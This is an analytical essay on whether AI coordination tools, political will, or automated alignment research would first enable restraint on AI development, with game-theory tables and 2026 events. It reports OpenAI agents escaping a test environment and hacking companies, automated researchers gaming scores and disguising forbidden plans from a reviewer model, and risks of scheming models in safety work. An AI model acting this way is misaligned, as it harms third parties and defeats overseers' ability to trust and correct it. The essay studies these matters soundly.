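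People could speed up alignment research in the same way, and Forethought recommends that too. But the developer in the example takes only one month to adopt its model, so better preparation can save it at most a month. Saving more time would require making models capable of alignment research earlier. The government takes far longer to adopt AI, so preparation can save it more time and is therefore more likely to favour coordination tools.

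Building a useful tool does not take a large organisation. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the Metaculus Cup, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that seven of the top ten bot makers in the spring tournament were hobbyists. However, a tournament has clear rules and quick scores, while a hobbyist who builds a treaty tool may never find out whether it gives good advice.

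### Users who do not need government procurement

A ministry may need two years to adopt a tool across its whole staff, but reaching an agreement may require only a few people to use the tool. Several groups could start using it without any government buying anything.

Think tanks can probably adopt coordination tools most easily. They can buy a subscription, use it on public documents and pass the results to officials as an ordinary paper. IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* describes a simulator for a peace agreement between Ukraine and Russia, which the Strategic Headwinds project built to help Western diplomats. The simulator draws on a database of 374 peace agreements. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) includes forecasts from three AI systems alongside those of experts, so any official can read them without approving any software.

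Suppose a think tank takes two months to adopt a model, four more to draft and check a compromise clause on reporting large training runs, and another five to persuade a friendly delegation to propose it. The clause reaches the negotiations at month 11, two months before alignment research is usable. The other delegations don't need to trust the model, because they can read and judge the clause themselves. But the think tank lacks the governments' confidential comments, so the clause may fail because of an objection that nobody has made in public.

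Legislators' staff are in a similar position when they work with public material, such as comments on a bill. Individual negotiators could gain even more. A delegation of two cannot attend every parallel session or read every proposal overnight. A model that summarises the sessions and proposals would let it take part in discussions it now misses. Large delegations can use the same tools, though, and have more staff to use them well.

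Companies can use coordination tools without involving a government, and some already do. In 2022, Walmart began using a platform from the company Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that people could not practically have handled one at a time, as Vaccaro and colleagues describe. AI developers could use a mediator to work out a joint commitment, such as running certain tests before training a larger model. Unlike a think tank, they could bind themselves by contract. The commitment would not cover companies that stayed out, and competition authorities might object to an agreement between rivals to slow down.

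### No published trial with diplomats

The evidence from actual diplomacy is thin. No published trial from 2026 appears to have measured the effect of officials or diplomats using these tools in a real negotiation, although governments may have run confidential trials.

In the nearest example, from July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries met at the UN climate secretariat's campus in Bonn and used AI to set out their priorities and find common ground, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). These were real negotiators, but they came from one continent and were preparing shared positions rather than bargaining with opponents. The account also does not compare them with a group that worked without AI.

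*AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, reports on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, held by the Doha Forum and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The participants worried most about trust, confidentiality and AI misrepresenting the parties. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds recommend starting with a narrow pilot, a tool for simulating scenarios, which suggests they do not think mediators are ready to rely on AI in live talks.

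More pilots would not help much unless somebody evaluated them. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* describes a panel where Robyn Scott presented survey results in which over 90% of public servants were optimistic about AI's potential, but most pilots lacked systematic evaluation.

This gap weakens the case that coordination tools can come first. If the models of 2024 were good enough for simple mediation, diplomats have had about two years to try them. The lack of published trials could mean that slow adoption is the main obstacle, or that the tools do not yet help with real diplomacy.

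### Why statecraft is harder than the experiments

There are good reasons to suspect that it has not. Participants in the Habermas Machine study were members of the public with their own opinions and no obvious reason to lie about them, whereas diplomats have instructions from their governments and often hide what they would accept. A speaker on the Digital Watch panel named three technical problems for AI in diplomacy: deliberate misrepresentation, modelling how parties respond to each other over time, and deciding what counts as success when several parties want different things.

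A majority vote can't settle the matter either. In the group of three, draft A wins by two votes to one, but it fails if the third member is a country whose absence would make the agreement pointless. A tool for treaties would have to look for a draft that every essential party prefers to no agreement, and for some combinations of interests no such draft exists.

The advice itself can also be bad. IFIT, an institute that works on peace negotiations, found in a July 2025 study that all the major language models gave dangerous advice about conflicts. Newer models may do better. Benjamin Jensen, who works on such tools at CSIS, acknowledged to WBGO (2025) that his team had sometimes got unintentionally funny answers to serious questions.

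Supporters can answer that the first useful tools can leave negotiation to people. They can sort comments, translate drafts, look for overlooked compromises and help a mediator prepare, with people checking the results. Atalan and colleagues take roughly this view, since they want AI to support mediators who stay in control. This answer makes early use more plausible, but a tool that saves a mediator three hours of reading may have little effect on whether two rivals agree to slow AI development.

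Private users also can't sign treaties on a government's behalf. They can only improve the proposals and forecasts that officials see, and officials may ignore those. Alexander is pessimistic about this. He points out that people already have AI systems that could correct obvious mistakes and often don't consult them.

Alexander's own behaviour illustrates the problem. He asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement has put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at. He may be right, given their record on AI, but he got the forecasts within minutes and set them aside as soon as they were unwelcome. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*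 (2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that using forecasts in decisions may be harder than making them accurate.

### Coordination tools in the wrong hands

Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help small groups gain power and keep it at the expense of the rest of society. It is particularly worried about tools that let people make binding commitments. These could let someone extort others with a credible threat, or lead humanity to lock in choices before it understands them well enough.

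Who gets the tools first may matter as much as what they do. A commenter on a forum post by Lizka Vaintrob about the essay worried that an authoritarian government could use superior strategic insight to entrench itself without the public learning that the technology existed. Vaintrob agreed that differences in access matter. Another commenter suggested, as a partial defence, that checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than writing a good proposal, so outsiders have an advantage as long as they can see what a group is planning. They lose that advantage if the group coordinates in secret, and confidentiality is one of the features diplomats want most.

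Negotiators would also need to consider who made their tools. A treaty to slow AI development would restrict the companies that build the best models, and a delegation might be using one of those models to assess the treaty. A slight bias towards weaker limits would be hard to notice in any single summary. The delegation could run the same documents through models from several developers and compare the results, but this would not reveal a bias that all the models shared.

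## The case that authority and political will decide

On the third view of which strategy comes first, the main obstacle to restraint is that a government may not want to slow AI development, even if its delegation has an accurate and unbiased tool. Restraint begins only when someone with the authority to impose it chooses to, so better tools and faster adoption do not determine which strategy becomes available first.

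Carlsmith's March 2026 essay on restraint comes close to this view. Writing for himself rather than his employer, Anthropic, he calls widespread political will the first and most central bottleneck to serious restraint. He also suspects restraint is harder to hand over to AI systems than alignment research is, because restraint depends on what people and institutions want. But he thinks political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that AI labour could make more kinds of agreement realistic.

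The earlier arithmetic gave the date when a government can use coordination tools. Restraint that relies on those tools also needs a decision:

start of restraint = the later of (date the tools are usable, date those with authority decide)

In the starting example, the tools are usable at month 24 and alignment research at month 13. If the government decides to seek restraint only at month 40, halving its adoption lag to 12 months does not bring restraint any sooner. If it decides at month 6, halving the lag brings restraint forward from month 24 to month 12, one month before alignment research. The third view is, in effect, that the government usually decides after the tools are usable.

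### Who has to agree

Some restraint needs no tools, because a company can slow down on its own. OpenAI paused some of its training after a security breach in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that drops out of the race can still publish safety research for the others, as Carlsmith points out, but it can't make them use it.

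He is comparatively optimistic about governments restraining the companies in their own countries. Before taking a risky step, a company would give a regulator its evidence that the step is safe. The regulator would keep the company's trade secrets confidential and decide whether the company could go ahead. Aviation regulators already approve planes without building any, and the manufacturers do not have to merge or share their designs with each other.

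No neutral regulator has authority over both the United States and China. Carlsmith expects that American officials would assume their secrets would leak immediately if they had to submit their evidence to an international body with Chinese staff. The two countries could share their methods openly instead, but the leader would then give up its lead in algorithms and could not regain it if the agreement collapsed. A ban with no procedure for approving new models would avoid this problem, but Carlsmith considers the lack of a procedure a serious flaw because he doubts that a ban could last for decades.

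It is also harder to check what another country is doing. Advanced AI chips come from a few suppliers and usually sit in large data centres that use a lot of power, so inspectors have something to look for. Research on better algorithms is much easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. At that rate, if the leading developers paused, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up after log₂(10), or about 3.3, halvings, which takes about 27 months. A project with a hundredth would need about 53 months.

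Progress might be slower during a pause, or faster if AI systems do the research. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous development for at least a few years. He is more worried about the surveillance that a longer pause might require, since governments could abuse it.

### When going slow is stable

Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may make the problem look harder than it is. In his two-country example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes, so each country does better by holding back if the other does too.

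What each country should do also depends on how much it values each outcome. Suppose it values extinction at 0, a world that its rival leads at 0.6, a world that neither dominates at 0.8, and a world that it leads at 1. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. These values are illustrative and are not Carlsmith's. Multiplying them by the chance of survival gives the following table.

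| | Rival goes slow | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slow | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | ½ × 0.5 × 1 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.37 |

The country does better to rush if its rival rushes (0.37 against 0.24) and to go slow if its rival goes slow (0.72 against 0.50). When both countries see the choice this way, neither gains by changing course alone, whether both are rushing or both are going slow. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

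In practice, a country has to guess what its rival will do. If it thinks the rival will go slow with probability p, then going slow is better when

0.72p + 0.24(1 − p) > 0.50p + 0.37(1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 37%. The countries therefore do not need complete trust. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling here, because a government that announces that its rival will never slow down gives the rival a reason not to.

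Waiting may not be a stable outcome for both governments if one has different beliefs or values. A government that values a shared world at only 0.5 gets 0.45 from waiting, so it would rush even if it were certain that its rival would wait. A government that puts the risk from rushing at 5% would do the same, because it expects 0.95 from rushing and at most 0.8 from waiting. No verification tool would change either government's choice, because neither is worried about being cheated.

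The case for restraint is stronger if each country's AI could independently cause extinction. If both countries rush, the chance of surviving both AIs is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Rushing against a rushing rival is therefore worth at most 0.2, less than the 0.24 from staying slow, so each country should go slow whatever the other does. Carlsmith also mentions this possibility, although a government would have to believe those risks before acting on them.

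### Why each strategy needs the other

The 10% risk in the example depends on what people do with the extra time. If waiting reduced the risk only to 40%, going slow together would be worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, slightly less than the 0.50 from rushing. Restraint is therefore much more attractive if alignment researchers use the delay well.

In *AI for AI safety*, an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith says that safe development depends on progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so if the problem is hard, a pause that relied on them might have to be very long. AI systems could get more done in the few years that a coalition might be able to sustain a pause. Carlsmith would therefore want an agreement to pause to leave enough computing power and capable enough models for automated alignment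 research.

Alignment research needs the time just as much. Suppose it becomes usable at month 13 and takes 24 months to make the next generation of models safe, finishing at month 37. If developers would otherwise build that generation at month 25, somebody has to delay it by 12 months. An agreement to do so at month 24 would come after the research became usable but still be in time. If the research took only 12 months, it would finish at month 25 and no delay would be needed.

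Alignment research can start years before any agreement and still fail for lack of time, and an early pause could expire before researchers produce anything useful. Which strategy starts first therefore matters less than whether both are working before developers build a model they can't make safe.

Delay could also mean more deaths, because safe superintelligence might prevent many. Carlsmith assumes that each year a person has a 0.75% chance of dying and civilisation has a 0.1% chance of some other existential catastrophe. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks reductions of that size would be quite easy to achieve for a few years, though maybe not for decades. The calculation assumes a pause that works perfectly, so it is little help in judging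 a badly enforced one.

The strategies can still conflict, because partial success in alignment could weaken the will for restraint. Suppose alignment research cuts the risk of extinction from rushing to 20%, while the risk from waiting stays at 10%. Rushing against a slow rival is then worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 0.72, so a country might race despite the danger. Some supporters of a ban want people who work on AI safety to give up almost all technical research. Carlsmith disagrees, and adds that technical work can help persuade people that restraint is necessary.

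### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the ability to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

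The signatories' reasons were that AI progress might soon outpace people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. Axios also points to a series of alarming disclosures, including OpenAI's admission on 21 July that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He had also discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials.

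Neither account mentions an AI coordination tool that helped bring the signatories together. The signatories wanted the option of restraint but wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the pace, which is awkward for the strictest version of the third view.

But the signatories could not have imposed restraint even with better tools. The letter binds nobody, and according to a count that thezvi reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed it, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned a month earlier that US antitrust law might prevent even the companies' chief executives from making a deal with one another. The think tank IFP supports some preparation but objects that "pacing" is vague and could cover many different policies. A government could therefore accept the letter's request without committing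 to any particular limit.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a more specific proposal for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he was convinced because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but argued that even an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the danger.

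Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which needs nobody else's consent. Amodei considers the evaluators essential for checking any promise to slow down. They are people from organisations such as METR, so this form of verification can start without an AI tool.

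Altman agreed that AI development needed pacing and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but later said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would be a poor substitute for restraint, because developers could keep using their newest models internally while governments waited longer for access.

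In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI development. Amodei does want to keep China behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. In the two-country example, a government that thinks its rival wants a pause to stay ahead has less reason to value the shared outcome.

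Others objected to Amodei's role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His criticism is also about authority, but he wants companies to have less of it. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants governments to require the evaluators and support the limits.

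By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wanted legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the five principles voluntarily. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reads them as a minimum and considers even Anthropic's standards for itself badly inadequate.

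### A hotline and a voluntary accord

Governments also acted in September, but on a smaller scale. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) said the next exchange was due by November. That month, Amodei still described these as steps to establish a hotline and encourage further cooperation.

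The motives are harder to judge than Amodei's because the two governments were also negotiating about trade. No AI coordination tool is known to have played a part, although governments keep most summit preparations secret. A hotline would let one government warn the other about an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. If both sides reported honestly, each might become more willing to believe the other's later promises, though the hotline would not limit what either country built.

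Four days after that announcement, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies do not have to use a common auditor or testing method.

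Part of the text looks like a response to that year's incidents. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Public confidence was another motive. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for it at the White House. None of these reports mentions an AI coordination tool.

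The accord does not require anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later, and outside auditors could then help verify compliance with a limit on development. In November, Amodei welcomed the accord for advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but he was asking for legislation that would go further.

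The accord came less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, so people with authority can agree on a text quickly when they want to. They agreed on audits but left out the slowdown that Trump had rejected. This fits the third view fairly well, but it is a weak test of how much tools matter, because nobody yet had the tools that the July signatories asked for.

### How tools could change the decision

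The main reply to the third view is that the two dates in the formula for restraint are linked, because tools that make compliance easier to check could bring the decision forward. In the two-country example, a country will race if it thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will go slow, but will wait if it thinks the chance is 50%. Monitoring that raised its estimate from 30% to 50% would therefore change its choice, even if its goals stayed the same.

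Carlsmith's examples of such monitoring include chips that reveal their location and ways to prove what a training run did. He thinks AI labour could help develop these methods, and that AI-assisted evaluation might let countries show that a model is safe without handing its secrets to a rival. He also points out that people are less likely to set up an agreement if they can foresee that it will fail. A government might therefore appear to lack the will when it actually lacks confidence that anyone could enforce the agreement.

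The government that doubts the danger, putting the risk from rushing at 5%, would race even with perfect monitoring. If it accepted that waiting together leaves a 10% risk, waiting would be worth 0.72 to it, so it would prefer to wait only if it put the risk from rushing above 28%. Better forecasts and risk assessments might persuade it, but they would have to raise its estimate of that risk more than fivefold.

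Altman and Amodei changed their positions after an accident. Tools could in principle provide equally convincing evidence without an accident, but they could also weaken political will. The two AI forecasters that Scott Alexander consulted gave an enforced US–China treaty very little chance. A government that believed those forecasts would have little reason to expect restraint from the other side and might race as a result.

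If a government rejected a limit as impossible to enforce, then accepted it after seeing a working monitoring system, that would be direct evidence that tools can change political will. Records of the negotiations would have to show that the system was the reason, since a change of leader or a recent accident could also change a government's position. A trial could provide earlier evidence. Researchers could give two groups of officials the same briefing, let only one group use a forecasting or verification tool, and ask both groups before and after what limits they would support. Officials might answer differently if the limits were real, so the trial would be more convincing if some of them later voted on or negotiated such limits.

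Evidence for the third view would be a case in which governments on both sides trusted the monitoring, agreed that the danger was serious and still refused to slow down. Better tools would probably not have changed their decision, because the governments already had everything such tools could offer.

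## How quickly developers turn new models into alignment research

All three views rest on the assumption that a developer can put a new model to work quickly. In the starting example, the developer's lag is one month. Access seems to come even faster, because staff often use a model before it has finished training. Producing alignment research that a company can safely rely on takes longer. In 2026, OpenAI also took some of its best models away from its own researchers.

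### Staff use models before release

Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep some of their best systems internal for as long as those systems are in use. Staff can also do more with a company's systems than customers can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says that companies often give researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let an internal system read private code or launch training runs. Alignment researchers need permissions like these because their agents have to train and test models.

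System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, confirm that staff use models before release. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes several. Anthropic deployed snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally throughout the late stages of training, and more and more staff used them. It also used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a pre-final version. The quoted passages give no dates.

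Only a partial date is available for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. Reuters reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls, so staff were working with the model by 7 August. OpenAI began releasing it to selected organisations on 3 September. The table includes GPT-4, from 2023, for comparison.

| Model | Earliest known internal use | Release | Time between them |
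|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Six months before release | March 2023 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Late-stage training, no date | February 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Before release, no date | By June 2026 | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5.5 | Before the final version, no date | By June 2026 | Not disclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By 6 October 2026 | Unreleased in late November | At least 7 weeks |

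GPT-4 is the only model in the table for which the developer gave the full interval. The two figures for late 2026 are minimums and may be far too low. Anthropic has also said that staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development.

The premise therefore holds for access, and even understates the developer's advantage, because staff can work with a snapshot in March instead of waiting for the finished model in May. Outsiders also learn late what the best models can do. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at Mythos, but that progress is clearly speeding up once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A government that bases its plans on public models may think it has more time than it does.

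### What automated researchers have found

Early access helps alignment only if the models can do useful alignment work. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers on this problem.

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested a wider set of ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, invented claims, leaks of private information and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault, according to Anthropic's summary. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained. In most cases, they also did well under Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated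 conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, with an average of two and a half years. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten faults. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven faults, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

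The comparison favours the agents, partly because they could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check that the model had kept its other abilities. A researcher who saw these failures might have fixed them in an afternoon.

The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it benefits from luck. If 150 methods were all equally good, and random variation gave their scores a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the methods' true quality. The held-out tests suggest that luck does not explain the whole result, but the exact margin over the human researchers means little.

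Anthropic's summary makes the agents' lead on deception look particularly large because it compares the 85% of the gap that they closed with 20% for the human researchers, which is the average for six people's ideas. Anthropic says that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues are more careful not to treat the result as a direct comparison, and they concede that researchers at the leading companies might have produced better ideas with more time and stronger incentives.

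Another result may be better evidence of how much people can leave to the agents. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well, so the agents did not seem to need an expert to choose a starting point. But people had already chosen the faults and the tests. The agents also stayed close to the published literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variant of a known technique.

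The experiment on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 comes closest to what the argument from adoption delay requires. The agent ran on the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5, and the checkpoint had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 solutions within about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

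The agent used only about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. The two are not directly comparable, because the normal procedure has to produce good behaviour in general, while the agent worked on only ten faults. The agent also optimised its score on Petri, which was used for the final score as well, whereas the agents in the main experiments never trained against Petri. The result shows that a developer can get a weaker model to do some of the alignment work on a stronger one within days, but it does not show that the stronger model is then safe.

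The study appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and confines the claim to "well-characterized" failures to reflect the study's limits.

### How much research AI does

Companies publish more about AI's role in research generally than about its role in alignment. The general figures are still relevant because the same agents, code and computers can also be used for alignment.

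In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI "leads", which means it does most of a task under supervision after a person gives it a general instruction. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated, doing large parts of a task under close direction, on more than 90% of the work. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

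Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to rate the work. The 26% is therefore Anthropic's own estimate of Claude's contribution, made using Claude. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators monitor measures like this one.

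OpenAI made a similar claim that month. In *Research acceleration*, it said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim also relies on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

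An independent test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

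A month after the Kirgis study, Chen and colleagues used the same Claude model and got good results. Their agents had to raise a score, while those in the Kirgis study had to satisfy experts who knew the question well. This probably explains much of the difference in results, and it suggests that developers will automate the measurable parts of alignment research first, although two papers are a very small sample.

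The figures also depend heavily on what they measure:

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Anthropic's engineers ship per quarter, against 2021–2025 | 8 times as much | Anthropic |
| Productivity of staff using Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times as high on average | Anthropic |
| AI R&D that Claude leads | 26% | Anthropic |
| Automated "research intern" | Goal reached | OpenAI |
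| Pace of capability progress at Anthropic, against March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times as fast | METR, with confidential access |
| AI answers to the questions of two research papers | Both rejected | Kirgis and colleagues |

The figure for code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. Writing code is only one part of research, so an eightfold increase in code can come with a much smaller increase in the pace of progress.

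### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic's own assessment changed during 2026. In February, it judged that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from automated R&D was very low at that point, but considered the evidence inadequate because models had become too good for most of the tests to be informative and the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

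Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Three months later, METR published an outside assessment that found capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

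The two findings are closer than they look because they use different baselines. Suppose the earlier rate of progress was 1, the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for 60% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would now be 1.4, so AI is making progress about 1.4 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic's statement in August could therefore still be correct even though progress has doubled.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for a "dramatic" acceleration. It is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already met it. She had no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and did not see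 the confidential version.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and that it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is better than self-reporting because METR saw the data and does not sell models, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

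If the estimate is about right, governments are falling further behind developers, and alignment research has less time to succeed.

### Why the research takes longer than the access

Checking is one reason. As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says how much faster a whole process gets when only part of it speeds up:

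overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times as fast that part becomes. If agents do 80% of a project ten times as fast and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could only make it five times as fast. Alignment research may speed up less than ordinary programming, because people have to judge what the evidence shows as well as whether the code runs.

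The experiments may also get slower. Chen and colleagues' agents trained each model for about 30 minutes, so they could try around 150 methods in two days. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for several days. If each test took three days, five agents working in parallel would need about 90 days to try the same 150 methods. Chen and colleagues worry that this will make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities. They suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running, which would save time if the predictions were good.

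Rare or new faults are harder still, because nobody has built a test for them, and an agent that works by raising test scores needs one. A fault too minor to measure in today's models could be dangerous in later ones.

The developer also has to trust the agents. Stix and colleagues warn that a company might unknowingly assign safety research to a scheming model, one that covertly pursues its own aims, and that this model could then influence the training of the next. None of the cheating that Chen and colleagues caught looks like this. In two thirds of the cases, agents repeated runs in the hope of a lucky score, though some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The reviewer was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so a fault that made the agents untrustworthy might have affected it too. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus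 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

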